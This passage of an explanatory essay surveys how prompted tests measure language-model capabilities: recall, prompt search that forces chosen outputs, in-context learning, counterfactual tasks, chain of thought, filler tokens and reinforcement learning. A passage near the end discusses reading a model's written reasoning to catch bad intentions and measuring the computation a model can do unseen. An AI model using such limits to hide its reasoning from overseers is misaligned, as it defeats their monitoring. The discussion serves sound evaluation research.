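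With thinking, models trained to reason gave more consistently correct replies to the same question, so more varied answers are not the main reason thinking helps them. Inference is harder to rule out. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that these models didn't directly know but only 5–20% of the facts that had failed the encoding test, as one would expect if thinking mainly helps with recall. However, a model that has stored a fact has probably also stored related facts from which it could infer that fact, so the comparison doesn't fully separate recall from inference.

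Thinking improved recall most where recall was worst. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, reducing the gap between them from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues mention one mechanism from other recent work, in which the model writes down related facts that then serve as cues. Someone trying to remember a name may do the same by thinking about where they met the person.

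Xia and colleagues also found that models recovered more of the words they had missed when asked to reason about the definition and list candidates before answering. With five samples per word, this recovered 31.1 percentage points more of the English failures than retrying without reasoning, but only 5.8 points more of the Chinese failures.

Sok and colleagues found that thinking and first-token cues often fix the same errors. For each error Llama 3.1 8B made, they sampled 16 replies with step-by-step reasoning. At least one reply was right for 77% of the errors that the first-token cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. They treat one correct reply among the 16 as a sign that the fact was encoded, and attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues' test for encoding allows no thinking and requires most replies to be right. One correct reply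 in 16 is a much weaker requirement, which a lucky guess can meet.

### Asking the model whether it knows

People with a word on the tip of their tongue can usually tell that they know it. If models could do the same, a tester could just ask them. Xia and colleagues let models reply "TOT" if they felt they knew the word but couldn't retrieve it, and "DK" if they didn't know it. In the "unilateralism" case, Qwen2.5-72B used neither option at first and answered "isolationism" again. When told this was wrong and asked again, it replied that it didn't know the word, although a single letter was enough of a cue for it to produce the answer.

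In general, models asked right after a failed attempt were about as likely to report "TOT" for words they could not recognize as for words they could (odds ratio 1.06, interval 0.75 to 1.50, where 1 means no relationship). How often a model reported "TOT" depended mostly on its family. In a wider test of 14 models on the English words, Gemma 3 27B reported it 4 times and Mistral 7B 1,468 times, while the number of words a model recognized but couldn't name ranged only from 132 to 521.

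Models were also poor at predicting whether they could name a word. Xia and colleagues asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, their confidence that they could pick the word out of four. The researchers then measured how well the ratings separated the words a model could name from those it couldn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ratings scored 0.50–0.59, even when the prompt encouraged models to use the whole range of ratings. Disagreement among a model's 20 sampled answers separated the words much better, scoring 0.73–0.81.

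A probe of the model's internal state predicted its failures with scores of 0.58–0.72. The model may register internally that it is about to fail without reporting it, or the probe may only detect that the word is difficult. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) proposes testing for this by training a probe on a second model's internal state and using it to predict the first model's errors. If that works equally well, the original probe is detecting something about the question that any model could detect. Xia and colleagues used a simpler test, calculating how often the other five models had failed on each word. This predicted a model's failures better than its own internal state did, with scores of 0.86–0.93, so the probe was probably detecting mostly the difficulty of the word. None of these signals reliably separated the words a model would recognize from those it wouldn't.

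## Does passing a prompted test show that the capability is present?

A model can pass a test without having the capability the tester had in mind. The wording of the prompt may push it toward the right answer, worked examples in the prompt may teach it the task, or it may have memorized the usual form of the task during training. First-letter cues raised a small version of this problem, since the letter reveals part of the word.

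### Prompts that force an answer

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured how much a short prompt can control a model's output. They took snippets of Wikipedia text and chose a target token for each. A program then searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, placed before the snippet, would make the target the model's most probable next token.

When the target was the token that really came next in the article, the search found a working prompt more than 97% of the time on all three open models tested. For the 75 tokens that were already most probable under a model, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. With targets drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, it succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b, including for some tokens that had been among the least probable. The true figures may be higher, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt would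 work. The study tested only single-token targets.

If someone runs this search on "The capital of Australia is", it will probably find one prompt that produces "Canberra" and another that produces "Sydney". So finding a prompt that produces the right answer reveals almost nothing about what the model knows, because the search used that answer to build the prompt.

One prompt that works for many questions is much better evidence, because a short prompt cannot hold many answers. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, or 2¹⁶, so there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens. If a model knew nothing about 1,000 yes-or-no questions and guessed afresh under every prompt, each prompt would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of getting every answer right, so even a search through all of them would almost certainly not find a perfect one. The best prompt would still score about 73%, but only about 50% on new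 questions. A tester who tunes a prompt should therefore report its score on questions that were not used to tune it.

### Do worked examples teach the task?

Models often do better when the prompt contains a few solved examples. Researchers call this in-context learning, although the model's weights don't change. If the model does learn the task from the examples, a good score shows that it can learn the task, but not that it could already do it.

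Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that the examples in a prompt often just locate a task the model has already learned. Their main evidence was translation. Ten pairs of sentences cannot teach anyone French, so a model that translates well after reading them must have learned French in training.

Reynolds and McDonell also found that examples were not always needed. They scored translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. One GPT-3 model scored 27.9 with ten examples in the format OpenAI had used. It scored 33.3 with no examples and only the labels "French:" and "English:" around the sentence. Adding one example to this simpler prompt lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story. But this was a single task, and a smaller model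 did slightly better with OpenAI's ten examples than with the labels alone. OpenAI had also reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples, a test that Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned the idea into a theory. They assume that a hidden "concept" shapes each training document, such as the habit in short biographies of giving a person's nationality after the name. To predict the next word, a model has to infer which concept is at work:

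P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The sum includes every concept. In the paper's example, the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was". Suppose, using invented figures, that the model initially gives occupations nine times the probability of nationalities, and that each example is ten times as likely under nationalities as under occupations. After two examples, the odds in favour of nationalities rise from 1:9 to 100:9, a probability of about 92%, and "Polish" becomes the likely answer. The examples contain nothing about Curie, so the model must have learned in training that she was Polish.

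Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model converges on the right concept as the number of examples grows, even though a list of unrelated people looks unlike an ordinary document. One condition is that the concept was among those that generated the training text. The proof therefore explains how examples could help a model locate a task it already knows, but it doesn't rule out that models also learn new tasks from examples.

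### Examples with the wrong answers

If examples only locate a task, their answers might not need to be right. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* with six models, each scored in two ways, on 26 datasets that involved sorting texts into categories or choosing among options. They put 16 examples in the prompt, then replaced the examples' answers with random ones, so a positive film review might be labeled "negative".

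When the examples had random labels instead of correct ones, scores fell by at most five points, with an average loss of 2.6 points for sorting texts and 1.7 for choosing among options. Random labels are sometimes right, so Min and colleagues also tried examples in which every label was wrong. In three of the four combinations of model and task type they checked, the examples kept more than 90% of their benefit. In the fourth, performance fell by nearly 10%.

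Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the more common of the two scoring methods. The examples seem mainly to have shown the models what kind of text to expect and which answers to choose from.

But most of these experiments used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared models of many sizes on 16 datasets. They tested correct labels, random labels, and abstract labels, which replaced words like "positive" and "negative" with numbers. They changed the meaning of the numbers from prompt to prompt and gave no instructions, so the examples were a model's only way to learn what "0" meant.

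With random labels, accuracy was above chance even in the smallest models and hardly changed with larger models or more examples, but with abstract labels it rose with both model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did about as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. Large models can therefore use the way the examples pair texts with answers.

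The models may have learned very little from the prompt. A model that recognizes film reviews can guess that the two numbers mean "good" and "bad", and then only has to work out which is which. Pan and colleagues accept that this could be an advanced form of recognizing a known task.

Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, avoided this difficulty by disguising the texts instead of the labels. They replaced part of the vocabulary with unrelated words in two ways. In one version, each word always had the same substitute, so "school" might become "apple" everywhere. In the other, they drew a new substitute each time the word occurred. Both versions are hard to read, but only the consistent one contains a pattern that a model could learn.

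Llama 3.1 8B had to judge whether Amazon reviews were positive, with 60% of the vocabulary replaced. With 20 examples, it got 72.3% right when the substitutes were consistent and 64.7% when they were not. With 50 examples, the figures were 82.6% and 72.5%. Across four models and four datasets, consistent substitutes gave better results in 13 of 16 comparisons, though usually by five points or less. The gap was no larger for the 70-billion-parameter Llama than for the small one, which fits poorly with Pan and colleagues' finding that learning grows with model size. These gains don't prove that the models decoded the text. If "today" stands for "love", a model only has to learn from the examples that "today" tends to appear in positive reviews, though that is still learning.

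Recent work, such as *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), treats retrieving a known task and learning a new one as two strategies that models combine. How much the distinction matters depends on the test. If a model sees three solved questions about chemical elements and then names 70 other elements, and lucky guesses don't explain the score, it already knew those names, because the examples could not have taught them. But three examples of an invented rule can teach the rule, so a good score on that test is evidence that the model can learn such rules from a prompt.

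### Examples as cues to a memory

In *In-Context Exemplars as Clues to Retrieving from Large Associative Memory*, Zhao (2023) compares worked examples to the cues that help people remember. An associative memory recovers a whole from a part, as when a few notes bring back a tune. The standard mathematical model is the Hopfield network, which stores patterns in the strengths of the connections between simple units. When it receives an incomplete pattern, it updates its units, lowering a quantity called energy, until it settles into a stable state, ideally the stored pattern most similar to the input.

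Zhao shows that a modern version of this calculation has the same form as attention, the step in which a language model combines information from different tokens. The network measures how similar a query is to each of several patterns, turns the similarities into weights, and takes a weighted average of the patterns:

weight of pattern i = exp(γ × similarity of i) / sum of exp(γ × similarity) over all patterns

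With γ = 1, similarities of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With γ = 3, the best match gets a weight of 0.95, so the result is almost a copy of it. A poorly chosen example can take weight away from a good one, so adding examples does not necessarily help. On one sentence-parsing test, 20 examples that had worked well on other sentences gave a score of 73.9, compared with 71.2 for 20 random ones.

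The comparison gives limited support to the idea that examples bring out what a model has stored. In Toronto, the category names were cues for words already in the students' memories. In Zhao's equations, the query is compared with patterns that come from the prompt, and training supplies the numbers that transform them. The examples are therefore part of the memory as well as the cue. Zhao also points out that retrieval in this sense can produce a new completion rather than an exact stored pattern. We cannot tell from the equations alone whether a model could do the task before it read the examples.

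*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that a model can perform a task without examples or instructions if it is given the internal state it formed while reading examples in another run. This suggests that the examples put the model into a compact state that represents the task. That state could point to a procedure learned in training or describe one that the model has just worked out.

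### When 27 + 62 is 100

A model may also pass because the same task appeared many times in its training data. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by changing the rules of 11 familiar tasks. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base nine, which has only the digits 0 to 8. In base nine, 7 + 2 makes nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 also makes nine, which gives another 0 and a leading 1.

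Addition follows the same procedure in base nine as in base ten, but a model that has memorized base-ten sums will answer 89. The other tasks included a version of Python that counts list items from one instead of zero, and chess with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the new rules, for instance by asking which number comes next in base nine.

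GPT-4 and three other models of the time did much worse under the changed rules, and in arithmetic some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstanding the rules was not the main reason its scores fell. Giving it up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap, but the gap remained large in bases 9, 11 and 16. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11.

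However, on most tasks the models still beat chance under the new rules, and those that did well on the ordinary version tended to do well on the altered one. Wu and colleagues therefore describe reasoning and reciting as a continuum. They also see a sign of memorization in the fact that GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly with longer numbers in base ten than in other bases. This is less convincing, because there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers but 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many to memorize one by one. A better explanation may be that the model had a procedure for carrying that worked more reliably in the base most common in its training data.

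An altered task can also be harder than the original. Base eleven needs an extra digit, and sums in base nine tend to be longer. A model may also convert the altered task to the familiar version and solve that. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints a reply to 66 + 50 in base seven that converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base ten, adds them to get 83, and converts the result back to 146. This method is sound, but it has more steps than ordinary addition, so there are more chances for error. If a model that uses it scores lower in base seven, the difference could come from the conversions.

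### Changing the facts or the benchmark

One way to keep the difficulty equal is to change the facts but not the question. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) asked models the same questions about original and altered databases. An altered table might, for example, list a real singer as born in a different country. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well with original and altered data on questions that required only a direct lookup, but on those with the longest chains of reasoning, its accuracy fell from 77% with the original data to 58% with the altered data.

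The 19-point gap doesn't show how often the model relied on memory. If it recited remembered answers even after the tables changed, it would have done so for about 19% of the questions. If it used memory only when the tables didn't contradict it, it could have remembered the answers to 45% of the questions and worked out 58% of the rest, which also gives 77%. A tester could distinguish these cases by checking how many of the wrong answers on the altered tables were correct on the original ones.

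Smaller models can lose more accuracy. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When problems included a rule that contradicted what the models had learned, the accuracy of the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters, fell from 74.8% to 41.2%.

Paul's *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* compares whole benchmarks with their successors. Paraphrasing questions barely changed the ranking of models, but scores fell when the structure of the test changed. In figures from the first half of 2026, the score on SWE-bench was 93.9% for the Verified version and 77.8% for the Pro version, and the score on ARC-AGI was 84.6% for the second version and 0.37% for the third.

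These drops show the limits of what the earlier scores proved, but they are poor measures of recitation. The second ARC-AGI has static puzzles and the third has interactive games, so someone who solved every puzzle by reasoning might still do badly at the games. SWE-bench Pro was also designed to be harder.

### Do people do worse too?

Someone who adds quickly in base ten will probably be slow and error-prone in base nine, but we wouldn't conclude that they can't add. If people also lose accuracy on unfamiliar versions of a task, a drop in a model's accuracy doesn't prove that it was reciting. Wu and colleagues, who did not test any people, reply that people might do worse under time pressure but could probably adapt if they had enough time.

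To settle the point, a study needs people who take both the familiar and the altered versions, or two similar groups who take one each. The people and the models should get the same problems, instructions, examples and comprehension checks, and the people should have enough time. The study can then compare how far the scores of people and models drop. If people fall from 95% to 85% and a model falls from 95% to 60%, unfamiliarity alone lowers people's scores by 10 points, which leaves 25 points of the model's drop to explain. Details of presentation also matter. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) had to adapt its problems for people and then gave the models matching instructions and answer choices, which made the new results incomparable with its earlier ones.

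The dispute over letter puzzles with a reordered alphabet produced some of the needed evidence. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) gave such puzzles to 196 people and to GPT-4. Some puzzles required moving one place along the new alphabet, and others required moving two, which was harder for both. People did better than GPT-4 overall, but GPT-4 matched them when it could write and run programs, which it used to find the letters' positions. This result is what we would expect if GPT-4's errors came from difficulty with counting, as Webb and colleagues argue.

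But some of GPT-4's improvement with programs may have come from writing out its reasoning before answering, which it usually did in that test but could not do in the test without programs, where it had to give only the answer. The study also had no group of people who solved the same puzzles with the ordinary alphabet, so it cannot show how much the reordering hurt people's performance.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested people on both kinds of alphabet. According to the summary in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026), people were about as accurate with the altered alphabets, while the GPT models became much less accurate. A fuller version of the work, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), included comprehension checks and found that people did better on average than every GPT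 model tested. The reply that people also do worse therefore does not explain the gap for those models.

It would be wrong to assume that current models have the same weakness. Long and colleagues gave Webb and colleagues' puzzles to five newer models in 2026:

| | One place along | Two places along |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
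| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in the earlier study averaged 51.5% on the harder puzzles, and four of the five models scored higher. Both columns use the same reordered alphabet, so GLM-5.3's steep fall is not evidence that it was reciting the ordinary one.

GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores show that it can solve these puzzles. However, the puzzles all use the same reordered alphabet, and Webb and colleagues put their materials online in 2024, so later models may have been trained on them. A tester could easily check for this by shuffling the alphabet again.

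## Does asking for step-by-step reasoning reveal a capability or add one?

Some of GPT-4's improvement on the letter puzzles may have come from writing out its reasoning before it answered. Kojima, Gu and colleagues made this effect famous in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. They then added a line such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and took the first number that followed as its answer. The prompt contained no worked examples.

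| | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| text-davinci-002, GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| PaLM 540B, MultiArith | 25.5% | 66.1% |
| PaLM 540B, GSM8K | 12.5% | 43.0% |

MultiArith consists of math word problems that take several calculations to solve. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's PaLM were among the strongest models of their day, but their scores are now out of date.

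The improvement depended on what the added text said. On MultiArith, "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby" left text-davinci-002's accuracy at 17.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." left it at 18.8%. The single word "First," did almost as well as the full phrase, with 77.3%. Eight examples that gave answers without reasoning raised accuracy to 33.8%, less than the full phrase did.

Some of the paper's other gains came partly from the format of the answers. On a task about whether a coin is still heads up after four people each flip it or leave it alone, the phrase raised the score from 12.8% to 91.4%. But random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so a model that scored 12.8% must often have failed to give a usable answer. When Kojima and colleagues ended the prompt with a plain "The answer is" instead, the phrase raised the score from 53.8% to 87.8%.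 On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge, the same change of ending removed the gain. The arithmetic gains hardly depended on the ending, so they were real.

### Reasoning without the phrase

"Let's think step by step" contains no information about the problem, and the same five words work for thousands of different sums, so the model must do all the arithmetic itself. That is a good reason to think the phrase reveals a capability. It also made little difference to small models' results, as one would expect if it can only bring out a capability the model already has.

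Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, went further and removed the phrase asking for step-by-step reasoning. They gave base models only the question, between "Q:" and "A:". A model would normally start its answer with the most probable first token. They had it write ten answers, each starting with a different one of the ten most probable first tokens, and always choose the most probable token after that.

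One problem was to find the price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. By default, the large version of Google's PaLM-2 began its answer with "$60.00", which is wrong. Several of the other openings also led straight to 60, but the tenth began "We can calculate the price", worked through the discount and reached the correct answer, $64. When the model was asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, its default answer was "odd", but a different first token led to "1964, an even year".

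Picking the correct answer out of ten replies would give the model a lot of help, so Wang and Zhou instead picked the reply whose final answer had the highest confidence score. This score is the gap in probability between the most probable token and the runner-up, averaged over the tokens of the answer. For the glasses question, the gap was 0.994 in the reply that did the calculation and 0.029 in the default one. Choosing replies this way raised the model's GSM8K score from 34.8% to 63.2%. The step-by-step phrase did better, at 75.1%, but with the smaller Mistral-7B the new method scored 25.1% and the phrase 17.5%.

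Ordinary sampling was much less effective. PaLM-2 scored only 40.6% when ten random samples were put to a vote, because the model nearly always began with a direct answer, and a response that starts with a wrong answer such as "5" rarely reaches the right one. This explains how a single word like "First," had such a large effect in 2022.

Without being prompted to reason, the models produced correct reasoning when a problem needed one or two steps, but rarely when it needed three or more. With two possible coin flips, the new method raised PaLM-2's score from 70% to 94%, but with four, only from 48% to 55%, because the model lost track of the coin's state. Wang and Zhou think that on such tasks, prompts with worked examples partly teach the model how to solve them, since it mostly copies the method in the examples.

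So these models could already reason in writing, at least on easy problems, and the phrase made them do it. But the successful replies still contained written steps. The experiment shows that the models didn't need the request, and leaves open whether they needed the writing. The two can be kept apart like this:

P(correct) = P(steps) × P(correct | steps) + P(no steps) × P(correct | no steps)

Asking for step-by-step reasoning makes the model more likely to write out steps, which is a matter of what it tends to do. Whether the steps add anything depends on how the model's chance of answering correctly differs with and without them. The request may reveal a habit of writing steps, while writing them gives the model an ability it otherwise lacks.

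### Five cups and a hundred swaps

There is a mathematical reason to expect written steps to add a capability. Suppose five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row, and a model must give their final order after a list of 100 swaps. Each swap exchanges the cups in two positions.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is a stack of layers. Every token passes up through the stack, and each layer works from the results of the layer below. A model with 80 layers can therefore do only about 80 operations in sequence, each depending on the one before, between reading the last swap and starting its answer. A longer list of swaps lets the model do more work in parallel, but it doesn't add steps to that sequence.

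Now let the model write down the order after every swap:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| positions 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| positions 3 and 4 | C E D A B |

Writing out each line splits the hard problem into easy steps, because each step requires only the previous line and the next swap. Whatever the model writes becomes part of its input and is processed from the first layer again, so a hundred lines give it at least a hundred passes through the layers, one after another.

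Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. Earlier proofs had shown that transformers that answer at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input gets. The cup task requires simulating a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads its input. The states here are the 120 possible orders of the five cups. Mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that some tasks of this kind fall outside TC⁰, including this one.

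How much a model gains from written steps depends on how their number grows with the length of the input, n. If it grows only like the logarithm of n, the model gains very little. If it grows in proportion to n, as it does with one line per swap, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton. With a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The constructions behind these results use a slightly modified transformer and show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers that answer at once in TC⁰. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related proof from 2024, in which written steps replace the many extra layers that a serial problem would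 otherwise require.

The proofs don't rule out a model following a hundred swaps without writing out the steps, because they concern lists that grow without end. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so a model could work out all 50 neighbouring pairs at the same time, combine the 50 results into 25, and continue with 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1. That takes seven rounds, which might well fit into 80 layers. Each time the list doubles, the model needs another round, so it eventually runs out of layers. A model that fails at a hundred swaps without writing may have reached this limit, or it may never have learned this method.

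Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee success either. Small errors accumulate, as in the Tower of Hanoi, and a model that is 99% accurate on each swap would get through 100 swaps only about 37% of the time. Kojima and colleagues tested a much smaller version of the task, with three shuffled objects. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised text-davinci-002's score from 31.3%, about what guessing would give, to 52.4%, which is still not reliable.

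### Dots in place of reasoning

Written steps give a model both useful intermediate results and extra tokens to compute on. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) separated these two effects by replacing the reasoning with a row of dots.

"Let's Think Dot by Dot" describes an experiment in which a very small Llama model, with four layers, was trained on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model gets a list of numbers and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 are both 10, which counts as 0. With 12 three-digit numbers, there are 220 groups of three. A model that had to answer at once got 66% right, which was close to guessing, while one that could produce dots first got 100%.

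The dots carry no information, but the model still computes something at each of them. One dot can hold the sum of the first and second numbers, another the sum of the first and third, and so on. A later layer checks whether some third number completes any of these sums. The model can do this for all the pairs at once, which is why dots are enough. They don't lengthen the chain of dependent operations, because the model gets no new information from reading back a dot. Pfau and colleagues point out that even with a polynomial number of dots, a transformer stays within TC⁰. In the cup task, a hundred dots would give the model more room to work on pairs of swaps, but they could not replace a hundred written orders.

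Models had difficulty learning to use the dots. The ones that succeeded had also trained on written solutions that listed every pairwise sum, a layout that dots can imitate. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71%. Models trained on written solutions in which each step built on earlier results, as people's solutions usually do, almost always failed to use the dots. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better on ordinary questions when given filler text.

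Some later models do benefit from filler tokens without special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve* reports that when Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer competition problems without reasoning through them first, adding a line of counting before the answer raised its score from 45% to 51%. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found larger gains in open models. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", it raised DeepSeek V3's score from 54% to 72%. But a 480-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 improved only slightly on one task and not at all on addition.

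Filler also changes the prompt, so it could have helped in the same way any lucky wording does. Brauer and colleagues have good evidence that it did more than that. Filler didn't help when it came before the question, where the model could not yet work on the problem. They also copied the model's internal state at the filler dots from one problem into another that had the same number to add but a different fact. The first problem's answer typically rose from about 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer. The model had therefore stored something about the problem at the dots and used it.

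DeepSeek V3 sometimes gave the wrong sum when it had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. In those cases, both numbers could usually still be read from its internal state, but the sum could not. A tester who saw only the wrong answer might have concluded that the model didn't know the atomic numbers.

### Which questions gain from written steps

If written steps mainly help with long chains of dependent operations, they should help much more with arithmetic than with trivia. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared step-by-step and direct answers for 14 models on 20 datasets and found large gains from step-by-step answers mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, the two kinds of prompt gave almost the same accuracy unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from carrying out calculations, and a program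 built for that did even better. But Calderon and colleagues found that later models that reason at length also recall more facts that way.

Asking a model to reason step by step has lost most of its value. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School, 2025) reports that, for models without built-in reasoning, the request usually raised the average score a little but made some answers less consistent. Many of these models already wrote out steps without being asked. Models designed to reason gained little or nothing from the request and took longer to reply.

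Asking a model to reason cannot help much if it would reason anyway, but the reasoning itself can still help. Comparing the same model with more and less reasoning shows that effect better, and the differences can be very large, as they were for Gemini 4 Carbon on mathematical and rule-following tasks.

Models can now do more without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with no reasoning tokens. The model got 97% on GSM1k, a newer set of problems in the style of GSM8K, and 77% on a set of competition problems. Adding 500 filler tokens raised the competition score by 12 points. The model also followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error, but it solved only 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKen puzzles, in which the player fills a grid with numbers that satisfy arithmetic rules.

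Based on the same tests, Astra is estimated to succeed half the time, without writing out its reasoning, on tasks that take people roughly some length of time between 8 minutes and an hour. This estimate depends on adding ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assuming that Astra scores zero on them. The real results set no useful upper limit because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the benchmarks.

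One possible explanation is that Astra has a longer internal chain of computation. According to press reports, it is a looped transformer, which sends its data through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. (Sebastian Raschka has explained the design at length.) The depth of such a model depends on the number of passes as well as the number of layers, and if the number of passes can vary, so can the computation per token. But the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports in *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the computational depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, most of the progress came from better use of a similar depth. A transformer could then probably always have learned to solve grade-school problems without writing out the steps, and text-davinci-002, which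 needed to write them out, just hadn't learned to do so.

### The model alone and the model with room to write

A test that requires an immediate answer measures what a model can compute within the depth of its layers, while a test that lets the model write first also measures how well it can use what it has written. In 2022, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt moved text-davinci-002 from the first kind of test to the second. The phrase revealed a latent capability to solve most MultiArith problems in writing. It didn't improve the model's capability to solve them immediately, because a prompt doesn't change a model's weights.

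It seems fair to count the written steps as the model's own work, since it produces every line itself without a calculator. A person who can multiply four-digit numbers only on paper can still multiply. But when the prompt supplies the method, as the worked examples did for the harder tasks in Wang and Zhou's study, the score partly reflects the work of whoever wrote the examples.

Which test to use depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do a user's accounts should let it write as much as the user would allow. Someone who relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch bad intentions needs to know what it can work out without writing that reasoning down, and should test it with reasoning switched off, both with and without filler. For this second purpose, Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes measuring the longest chain of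 computation in a model that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written token. This length depends on the model's design, so it indicates a limit on what the model could do unseen but doesn't show what the model has learned to do.

When a model reasons by default, an ordinary prompted test already lets it reason in writing before answering, and the result depends on how many tokens it can use. Testers should therefore report the reasoning setting and token limit with the score. If a model fails the cup task because it reaches its limit after 50 lines, the failure shows that 50 lines were too few.

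## Does further training create reasoning ability or make it easier to reach?

Recent models usually reason before they answer, even when not asked to, because their developers have trained them to. The main method is reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. The method doesn't require worked solutions for the model to learn from. It suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer against the known one or run the code.

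Further training can double a model's score on hard problems. The base model may already have been able to solve the extra problems but rarely did, in which case its low score understated its ability. Or the training may have created an ability that the base model lacked.

The algorithm itself gives a reason to expect that the ability was already there. A common version, called GRPO, computes an "advantage" for each attempt by comparing it with the other attempts at the same problem:

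advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, those two get an advantage of about +1.7 and become more probable, while the wrong ones get about −0.6 and become less probable. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards, so rewards can only strengthen what the model already gets right occasionally. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the all-wrong case occurs on exactly the problems the model most needs to learn from.

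### Giving a model hundreds of tries

To find out what a model gets right now and then, testers let it try many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try will nearly always fail a test that allows one answer, but in 256 tries it will succeed at least once about 99% of the time.

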